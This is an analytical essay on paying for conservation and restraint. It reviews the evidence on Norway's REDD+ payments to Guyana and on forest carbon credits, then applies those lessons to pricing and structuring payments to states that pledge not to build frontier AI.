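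### Whether the payments reduced clearing

Guyana's forests came under more pressure during the agreement than before it, because gold mining causes most of the country's deforestation and the price of gold had soared after the financial crisis. *Evidence That a National REDD+ Program Reduces Tree Cover Loss* (Roopsind, Sohngen and Brandt, 2019) estimates what would have happened without Norway's money, using a "synthetic Guyana" built from data on similar forested countries, including Suriname and Gabon, and on factors such as mining profits and population. Between 2010 and 2015, the real Guyana lost 35 per cent less tree cover than the synthetic one, which kept 12.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the air. If that is right and the whole $250 million is the cost, Norway effectively paid about $20 a tonne rather than $5. That is still less than many estimates of the harm a tonne does.

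*The politics and performativity of REDD+ reference levels* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the high baseline "all but guaranteed" success on paper while people used the forest as before, and that Norway's payments never had a clear relationship with the deforestation rate. Tim Laing, an economist who has studied the programme, pointed out in Mongabay's *Guyana refutes findings that deforestation skyrocketed after REDD+ payments stopped* (2019) that little of the money was spent in Guyana during those years, so it is unclear how it would have stopped a miner from felling trees. Miners had also learned to extract more gold from less land, which the synthetic Guyana may not have captured.

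The synthetic comparison is better evidence than the official baseline because it at least accounts for the gold price. The threat of losing future payments could also have influenced the government before it spent any money. But without a clearer account of what officials did differently, the 35 per cent figure supports only the conclusion that the agreement probably had some effect.

What happened after the payments ended is even less clear. Roopsind and colleagues found that tree cover loss increased, and Mongabay reports that it more than doubled. Guyana's forestry commission, which uses sharper satellite images, disputes this. It argues that the study's data count trees that died in the strong El Niño of 2016 as well as those that people cut down. The commission put deforestation at only 0.051 per cent in 2018, and both datasets show low losses that year. If clearing had surged because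 Norway stopped paying, we would expect the surge to have lasted longer than two years.

### The sale of forest credits

Guyana then turned to the carbon market. In 2022, the certification programme Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) issued it 33.47 million credits for the years 2016 to 2020, one for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Countries ordinarily earn forest credits by cutting emissions below their own past levels, so those whose emissions were already low have little to sell. ART therefore lets countries with a lot of forest and little clearing claim an extra amount each year, based on 0.05 per cent of all the carbon in their forests.

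Streck, Koenig and colleagues, a group of 16 carbon-market specialists, calculated that 84 per cent of Guyana's credits came from this adjustment. Only 5.3 million credits represented a fall in emissions. Guyana received 4.5 million credits for 2019, even though its emissions that year were above the historical average, according to Aster Global's *TREES Verification Opinion* (2022).

Hess, an American oil company with interests in Guyana's offshore fields, agreed to buy at least $750 million of credits between 2022 and 2032. Its first $75 million paid for credits from 2016 and 2017, according to Demerara Waves (2023). ART adopted the relevant version of its rules only in August 2021, so the prospect of earning these credits can hardly have influenced what Guyana did in 2016. The money could still encourage Guyana to protect its forest from now on.

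The market has since grown and become more contentious. By mid-June 2026, Guyana had earned about $196 million from forest credits that year, according to Carbon Pulse's *Guyana sees boom year for J-REDD+ revenues with nearly $200 mln income* (2026). A month earlier, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which awards a quality label to credits, had refused to approve the low-deforestation method without changes. None of the 58.4 million credits issued under it can carry the label, according to Eco-Business' *ICVCM approves another carbon credit standard, mangrove restoration rules as high integrity*. The council wants ART to require evidence that a country's future emissions are likely to be significantly higher than its past ones. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American group that supports the credits, notes in *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility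 of ART TREES HFLD* (2026) that airlines can still use them to meet their obligations under a UN scheme.

### The dispute over rewarding low deforestation

The first argument for paying countries like Guyana is fairness. If only falling deforestation earns money, a country that has cleared half its forest can be paid to slow down, while one that left its forest alone gets nothing. Employees who had never smoked would feel a similar resentment if their employer paid smokers to quit. EDF (2023) adds that the same new park or forestry law usually counts as additional where deforestation is high but not where it is low.

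The second argument is that low clearing may not last. About a fifth of the world's remaining tropical forest is in countries with low clearing, by the Norwegian ministry's estimate, and loggers and farmers could move there if others tightened their rules. *No Forest Left Behind* (da Fonseca, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2007) warned early on that schemes were likely to leave these countries out. According to Forest Trends' *Writing the Rules for a New REDD Paradigm*, Norway and Guyana told critics that they aimed to prevent a future surge in clearing. The danger was real, since the gold boom had already arrived. Mongabay's *In the Guyana Shield, the fight against deforestation is not ambitious enough* (2025) reports that clearing in the region is still relatively low but that illegal mining and land invasions continue to threaten the forests.

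Any country can claim that its forest will be in danger one day. *Questioning emissions-based approaches for the definition of REDD+ deforestation baselines* (Dezécache, Salles and Hérault, 2018) points out that countries with little clearing could forecast extremely high rates and collect large payments for doing nothing. The Integrity Council asks for evidence of the threat, which helps against unfounded forecasts but also gives a government a reason to plan a road through the forest to serve as that evidence. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's threats over uranium enrichment probably improved its nuclear deal.

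Critics also object that these payments can permit harm elsewhere. Hess has agreed to buy 37.5 million credits and describes them as part of its effort to reach net zero emissions. If they resemble the first batch, more than 31 million of them represent no reduction. If Hess would have produced and burned just as much oil without the credits, they only make its claims misleading. The harm is clearer when an airline has to cut or offset its emissions, because each credit it buys that represents no reduction replaces a real one it would have had to make or pay for.

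Streck and colleagues accept the argument for fairness but reject the offsets. Under their proposal, companies and governments could pay Guyana to conserve its forest as long as nobody counted the adjustment credits against their own emissions. This answers the objection about harm elsewhere very well, but it may raise less money, because companies that only want to help Guyana can stop paying at any time, without the need for offsets that would give them a reason to buy.

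### What made some payments more effective

The better Joint Implementation credits came mainly from countries that stood to lose by approving bad projects. Kollmuss and colleagues gave a high rating to 97 per cent of Germany's credits and had serious concerns about more than 80 per cent of Russia's and Ukraine's. Germany did not expect a large surplus of emissions allowances, so each worthless credit would have forced it to find another cut at home. Poland did expect a surplus, but it excluded projects that were already running, and 70 per cent of its credits still rated highly, so good rules can partly replace self-interest. In Ukraine, an official told the team that they "did not make a big issue of additionality".

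Credits were also more reliable when the seller had no other reason to cut emissions. Many of the best projects removed nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas, from the waste of nitric acid plants. A plant owner earns nothing by removing it, so without a law or a payment the gas would probably have continued to escape. Energy efficiency projects were much more doubtful because they often pay for themselves. But a lack of other motives is not enough, because a factory that makes money by destroying a waste gas has a reason to produce more of it. Two Russian projects that destroyed other industrial gases probably would not have existed without the credits, yet they earned far too many after safeguards were removed in 2011.

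Payments can prevent more emissions where people are already clearing forest. Norway also offered to pay Indonesia, which was losing forest much faster than Guyana. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022) found in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia's moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective* that the emissions avoided by Indonesia's moratorium on new concessions, valued at $5 a tonne, were worth far more than Norway's proposed payment. But they measured the effect of the moratorium, and Indonesia might have introduced some version of it without Norway's offer.

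The most reliable evidence comes from a much smaller programme in Uganda that paid landowners from 2011 to 2013. Researchers randomly chose which villages would receive the offer, so they did not have to guess at a baseline. Tree loss was 4.2 per cent in those villages and 9.1 per cent in the others, according to *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018). After the payments ended, the landowners resumed clearing slightly more slowly than their neighbours, so they did not rush to cut down the trees they had spared. The programme delayed clearing, which is worthwhile for a forest, but it did not make the landowners willing to leave the trees standing without payment.

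## How much an AI restraint pledge is worth and who should be paid

When Norway paid Guyana to limit deforestation, the two governments could measure how much forest remained. A government that paid Kenya not to build frontier AI would have nothing comparable to measure, because Kenya has never had frontier AI and probably would not have built it anyway. The paying government could still set rough limits on the price by estimating how likely the pledge is to matter and how much is at stake if it does.

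### A simple model

Let p be the chance that the state would otherwise become able and willing to build a frontier model, and k the chance that the pledge then stops it. Let V be the value the state would lose by stopping, and H the harm that others would avoid. The state's expected loss from the pledge is about p × k × V, and everyone else's expected gain is about p × k × H, before inspection costs and any effects on third states.

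The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that p is 1 per cent, k is 25 per cent, V is $20 billion, H is $100 billion, and the decision is ten years away. The pledge then has a one in 400 chance of changing anything. On average, it costs the state $50 million and saves others $250 million. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, money ten years away is worth about 61 per cent of its face value, so in today's money the pledge costs the state about $31 million and is worth about $153 million to others.

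Any payment between those two sums would leave both sides better off. The benefit is five times the cost because H is five times V, whatever the values of p and k. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on H and V, and the two chances affect only its size.

Inspections cost money even if the state never comes close to building frontier AI. If they cost $1 million a year for ten years, a present value of about $8 million, the deal is no longer worthwhile when p is below about 0.06 per cent, as it may well be for many small states.

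People disagree most about H. Someone who fears human extinction, as MIRI does, would put it far above $100 billion. Raising H to $10 trillion makes the pledge worth about $15 billion to others, but the state still loses only $31 million by making it. Fear of AI is therefore a good reason to cover the state's loss, but not a good reason to pay much more. If a government agrees with Alex Sobel that a superintelligence would endanger its builder as much as anyone else, it would put V near zero and should sign without payment.

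### How the price changes with p and k

The table keeps V, H and the discount rate from the example and changes only the two chances.

| Chance of becoming able and willing (p) | Chance that the pledge then works (k) | Cost to the state | Value to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | $3 million | $15 million |
| 1% | 5% | $6 million | $31 million |
| 1% | 25% | $31 million | $153 million |
| 1% | 50% | $61 million | $307 million |
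| 10% | 5% | $61 million | $307 million |
| 10% | 25% | $307 million | $1.5 billion |
| Any | 0% | Nothing | Nothing |

A low p justifies a small payment rather than none, just as a house that will probably never burn down is still worth insuring. But if k is zero, the pledge is worth nothing, even from a state that is very likely to build. The September 2026 call on frontier AI does not prohibit its signatories from doing anything, so its k is zero. The k of a pledge that a state can drop on four months' notice may not be much higher.

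Governments can raise k more easily than they can predict p. If inspections raised k from 5 to 25 per cent in a state with a p of 1 per cent, the pledge would be worth another $123 million to others, enough to fund many inspections.

The two chances, p and k, may also be linked. In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) studied how states such as Japan, North Korea and Iran used their nuclear programmes to bargain. As a state came closer to a bomb, it had more trouble convincing others that it would stop. If the same is true of AI, states with a high p will tend to have a low k, so a payer should not assume that the most capable state offers the most valuable promise.

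### Duties that bind at once

A state can be useful to others from the day it joins, whatever its p. It can register its chips, admit inspectors and refuse to host other countries' forbidden training runs, as MIRI's draft treaty would require. Suppose these duties cost a state $2 million a year and save other members $5 million a year in surveillance. Over ten years, the costs have a present value of $15 million and the savings $39 million.

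For a state with a p of 0.1 per cent, these duties are worth $39 million, and its promise about the future adds only $15 million. A state with no prospect of building frontier AI offers only the duties. Uruguay could therefore deserve payment for the inspections but almost nothing for the promise.

A pledge's effect on third states could be worth much more than any of these sums. If a pledge raised the chance of an agreement between the United States and China by a hundredth of a percentage point, and that agreement would avoid $10 trillion of harm, the pledge would be worth $1 billion. But nobody can measure a change that small, and anyone who wants a large payment can assume a change big enough to justify it. The nuclear and space records give little reason to think that promises from states without the capability influence the great powers, so a careful payer would leave this effect out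 of the valuation until there was evidence for it.

### Exaggerated prospects

A government that knows the formula has a reason to overstate p. If it can persuade others that its p is 5 per cent instead of 1, the apparent value of its pledge rises from $153 million to $767 million. To persuade them, it might announce a national AI programme, or buy a thousand H100s for about $31 million, and it could use the chips for something else afterwards.

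States have bargained like this before. According to Volpe, Italy and Japan played up the prospect of acquiring nuclear weapons in the 1960s, Italy to get more military assistance and Japan to recover Okinawa from the United States. In 1975, the CIA predicted that more states would "exploit their threshold positions". Volpe finds that a state's bargaining position is best when it first acquires the technology to enrich uranium or separate plutonium. By then its threat is believable, but it can still promise to stop without dismantling much.

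The equivalent moment in AI might come when a state opens its first large data centre and hires a team that can train models on it. Bluffing would probably be easier than it was with nuclear technology, because a data centre has many ordinary uses, while an enrichment plant in a country without reactors looks suspicious.

A state that starts a real AI programme in order to be paid to stop it is a worse problem than a state that bluffs. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, found that the Russian plants paid to destroy industrial waste gases all raised their output of those gases to unprecedented levels when they could earn more credits by doing so. Paying states to abandon AI programmes could likewise encourage them to start new ones, and some of the engineers might not want to stop.

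A cut-off date is one way to stop countries from building capacity in order to collect payment. The Multilateral Fund (2025) pays developing countries to meet their duties under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which now also limits HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The fund does not cover factory capacity installed after 1 January 2020, or after 1 January 2024 in a second group of countries. An AI fund could similarly exclude chips bought after a certain date.

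That would leave out future entrants, who have few chips yet. The payer could estimate p for them from national income, electricity supply and the number of trained researchers. A government is unlikely to double its electricity supply just to get a larger payment. The estimate should also come from someone with no stake in the deal, since Guyana's first baseline was about twenty times its historical rate of forest clearing.

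### Many small payments or a few large ones

Suppose donors put $1 billion into a fund and divide it equally among 150 states. Each gets about $6.7 million. The state in the example, which gives up $31 million by signing, would refuse. States with no prospect of building frontier AI would accept, since they give up nothing. The fund would collect many signatures, but few from the states most likely to build it.

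Verdier (2008) analysed this problem mathematically in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*. A treaty that offers every state the same terms has to satisfy the most reluctant one it wants to include, so it overpays all the others. If 100 states had costs spread evenly between zero and $31 million, paying each of them $31 million would total $3.1 billion, about twice what they needed. Individual deals avoid that waste but require a separate negotiation with each state.

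In Verdier's model, the cheapest solution is a modest treaty for everyone, extra deals for states that find restraint moderately difficult, and sanctions for those that would demand too much in return. This resembles what happened with the NPT. Verdier thinks that Mexico, Senegal and several others would probably have signed for much less than the treaty offered, and that St Lucia would have complied even if it had to pay. South Korea needed individual treatment. When it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France, the United States threatened to stop supplying a reactor under construction and promised to keep its troops in the country.

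Penalties can also replace payments. In the model, the founders must pay a state what it would gain from the weapon, minus the cost of building it and the penalty for staying outside the treaty. They can save money by threatening outsiders, as MIRI's draft does with its limits on chip sales. Small states could fairly object that the founders pay less only because they are bullying them.

The model assumes that everyone knows what each state would give up by holding back, so no state can gain by exaggerating it. The model also shares an uncomfortable implication with Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019), which treats concessions as a way to buy out a state's potential weapons. As Game Theory 101's *Bargaining over Proliferation* summarises that theory, a state that finds the weapon too expensive will abstain without any concession, while one that can credibly threaten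 to build it can get something for stopping.

Paying states according to what restraint costs them looks efficient but unfair. Two equally rich states might each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming able to build a frontier model. If able, the first, which has a peaceful government, would have a 10 per cent chance of wanting to build one, while the second, which is more ambitious, would have a 50 per cent chance. Their values of p are then 1 and 5 per cent, so restraint costs them $31 million and $153 million respectively. A payer who covered these costs would give the ambitious state about five times as much, which would give the peaceful state a reason to make threats.

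The payer could ignore willingness, which is easy to fake, and pay both states according to their ability. The second state will not sign for less than $153 million, so the total rises from $184 million to $307 million. Treating the two states alike therefore costs an extra $123 million, which may be worth paying because it removes the reward for threats and other governments are watching. The Saudi nuclear deal set a bad example in this respect.

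Early signatories could also ask for a clause like the Emirati one, promising terms no worse than a neighbour's. If 50 states had such a clause and it covered the amount paid, every extra $10 million for a latecomer would cost the payer another $500 million. The payer would either refuse a deal worth having or run out of money. A more workable clause would guarantee everyone the same formula, so a latecomer could get more money for giving up more but not for bargaining harder.

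### Access that poorer states are owed anyway

Some advocates of sharing AI's benefits do not see it as payment. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons for sharing. It could speed up growth in poorer countries, where most of the world's nearly 700 million extremely poor people live. It could help those countries make their own decisions about technology. It could also secure cooperation, for instance by tying access to membership of a safety agreement.

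The first two reasons conflict with the third. If rich countries owe Kenya access to medical AI because it would save lives there, they owe it whether or not Kenya signs a pledge, so they cannot also offer it as a reward. They also could not easily threaten to withdraw it if Kenya broke the pledge, because that would hurt patients who had no part in the breach. And a country that wants to control its own technology may think it should refuse a restraint pledge.

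Additionality also applies to what the payer offers, because a benefit that a state would have received anyway, through the market or as a matter of justice, cannot induce it to do anything. Dennis and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free models. Wiaterek and Snoeij observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China shapes who gets AI's benefits. The best open-weight models now come from China, so an American threat to cut off access will not sway a government that can download a Chinese model a few months behind the American ones.

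Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. This would restore access as a bargaining tool, but the recipient would only regain what it had before.

The fairness argument is strong for basic services, but nobody owes another government a cluster of advanced chips or unrestricted use of a model that can design weapons. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines sharing wealth and technology with stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities. On that view, a leading state could give everyone health and farming tools and reserve early access to its best models, subsidised computing and cash for states that accept limits.

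Those reserved benefits should be chosen carefully, because chips and training courses could help a state build the AI it has renounced, just as some nuclear assistance helped states build weapons they had promised not to build. Remote access that the provider can switch off is safer, but it leaves the state more dependent on the provider.

### Four ways to pay

**Giving every member equal benefits** is the simplest design, and it gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. It works well for things that many states can share cheaply, such as safety test results or access to a model. Members could also get access to a market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a plan by Trager and co-authors for a body that would certify whether states meet international standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states,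 so membership would be valuable even if nobody paid the members.

Cash is harder to share equally because countries differ so much in population. In the $1 billion fund, an equal share per state would give Iceland about $17 per person and Kenya about 12 cents. Shares based on population would be fairer to Kenyans, but most of the money would go to a few very large countries.

Paying for inspections and chip registration gives the payer something it can check, and the sum depends on the work involved instead of a guess about 2036. The Multilateral Fund already does this on a small scale. A country that uses little HFC for servicing equipment gets a fixed sum between $135,000 and $360,000 to meet its first reduction target, and must promise to do so without asking for more. When it requests an instalment, it has to report on what it did with the previous one. The fund also pays up to $30,000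 for verification. The smallest users get much more per tonne, which makes sense because even a tiny country has to train customs officers.

Better inspections also reduce the penalty needed to deter cheating. By Verdier's formula, if a state would gain $20 billion by cheating and others pay it that much to abstain, the penalty has to be at least another $20 billion when inspectors catch half of all cheats. When they catch only one in ten, the minimum penalty rises to $180 billion, which no treaty could plausibly impose on a small country.

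The $31 million in the example would fund an annual payment of about $4 million for ten years, ending early if the state breaks its pledge. That is a fair price for the risk the state takes on when it signs. But it would be a very weak deterrent later, when the state stands to gain $20 billion from a breach, because losing even $4 million a year forever would cost it only about $80 million. To outweigh that gain, the payment would have to be about $1 billion a year. Paying that much to 100 states, nearly all of which will never be tempted to break the pledge, would cost $100 billion a year.

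Services could solve part of this problem because they can become more valuable as a country comes to rely on them. If AI services added 1 per cent to the output of a $100 billion economy, losing them would cost it about $1 billion a year, while the provider might spend far less to supply them. The Emirati reactors deter a breach in much the same way. But the threat of withdrawing services works only if the country has no good substitute, and a state that can build its own frontier model will soon have one.

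Paying states only once they near frontier capability saves money at first, because most never qualify. If members offered $20 billion to any state that came close, and each state had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the expected bill would be about $123 million per state in today's money. But the offer gives every state a reason to come close. Suppose it raises the chance from 1 to 5 per cent, and four out of five states that come close accept the money and stop. One state in a hundred would still build a frontier model, the same as without the scheme, and the expected bill would rise to $491 million per state.

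The timing is difficult too. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would have to start negotiating when a state ordered its chips, and its government would know they were in a hurry. Members could instead fix the price in advance and let it rise with national income, which governments want to increase anyway, rather than with the state's stock of chips. That would weaken the incentive to start a project to raise the price, but the price might be wrong for the state whose pledge turned out to matter.

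For most non-frontier states, it seems best to start with the second design and add equal access to cheap shared benefits. Larger payments make sense only for the few states with a substantial p, and only if inspectors can check what those states are doing.

### Whether the promised benefits would arrive

All of this assumes that the leading state keeps its promises, perhaps for decades. Potential recipients have reason to doubt that it will. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded it in 2023. They also warn that a country that plans around shared AI and then loses it could end up worse off than if nobody had promised it anything.

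*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could make a related promise credible to its rivals, that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper identifies two obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that penalties that matter today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

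Both problems also apply to sharing benefits, though their paper is not about that. A future president may not care about a promise made in 2027. OpenAI is a small example of changing intentions. It initially capped investors' returns and was to pass anything above the cap to a non-profit, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it later planned to drop the cap to attract investors.

The power shift is less clearly a problem for promises of payment than for promises of military restraint. If AI made the United States enormously rich, it could easily keep a promise to pay a fixed $1 billion a year. A promise to share a percentage of AI profits would be worth much more to recipients, but it would also be much more tempting to break.

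Patell and Guest sort costly signals by when the cost falls and whether it depends on what the state does later. Applied to benefit-sharing, they look like this:

- **Tying hands** means making it costly to break the promise, usually by making it in public. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners when the United States gained by it. They would probably be even more forgiving if the money stayed at home. Foreign disapproval matters only while the United States still needs other countries, and Finke regards it as uncertain whether states with advanced AI would keep gaining much from trade with states without it.
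- **Sunk costs** are paid at the start and never recovered. They are poor evidence of good intentions, because a state that planned to cheat would pay them too. For a recipient of benefits, however, this matters less. Kenya does not need to know what the United States intends if the money is already in its account.
- **Instalment costs** fall later, whatever the state does. An ordinary annual grant does not qualify, since Congress can cancel it. A trust fund comes closer. If the United States put $31 million into an independent trust today, the trust could pay about $4 million a year for ten years without another vote.
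- **Reducible costs** are paid at the start but can be recovered through good behaviour. The main example is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the promise is kept.

Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but they see three difficulties with escrow. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can break the promise the next day. It is hard to choose a sum that is large enough to matter after a power shift and small enough for Congress to accept. And a sufficiently powerful country might take the deposit back by force.

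Their most practical suggestion is to keep American AI chips in another jurisdiction. American companies could use them remotely as long as the United States kept its word, and the host could seize or destroy them otherwise. The Emirates, which host American data centres, already have something like this. If the arrangement backed a restraint pledge, though, a host that seized the chips would acquire the hardware it had promised not to use for frontier training. The agreement would have to let the host disable the chips but not keep them, and disabling them would hurt the United States without compensating the host.

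Patell and Guest are more optimistic about scenarios in which nobody is sure that one country will gain overwhelming power. A promise then does not have to withstand every temptation to break it, and several imperfect safeguards together may be enough. This is probably the more realistic scenario for benefit-sharing, at least over the next few years.

A state's ability to enforce the bargain depends on its p, the chance that it would otherwise build frontier AI. If the United States stopped paying South Korea, South Korea could start building. Kenya could also abandon its pledge, but no one would have much reason to worry. States with a low p therefore have the most reason to ask for payment in advance, even though they have little claim to a large one.
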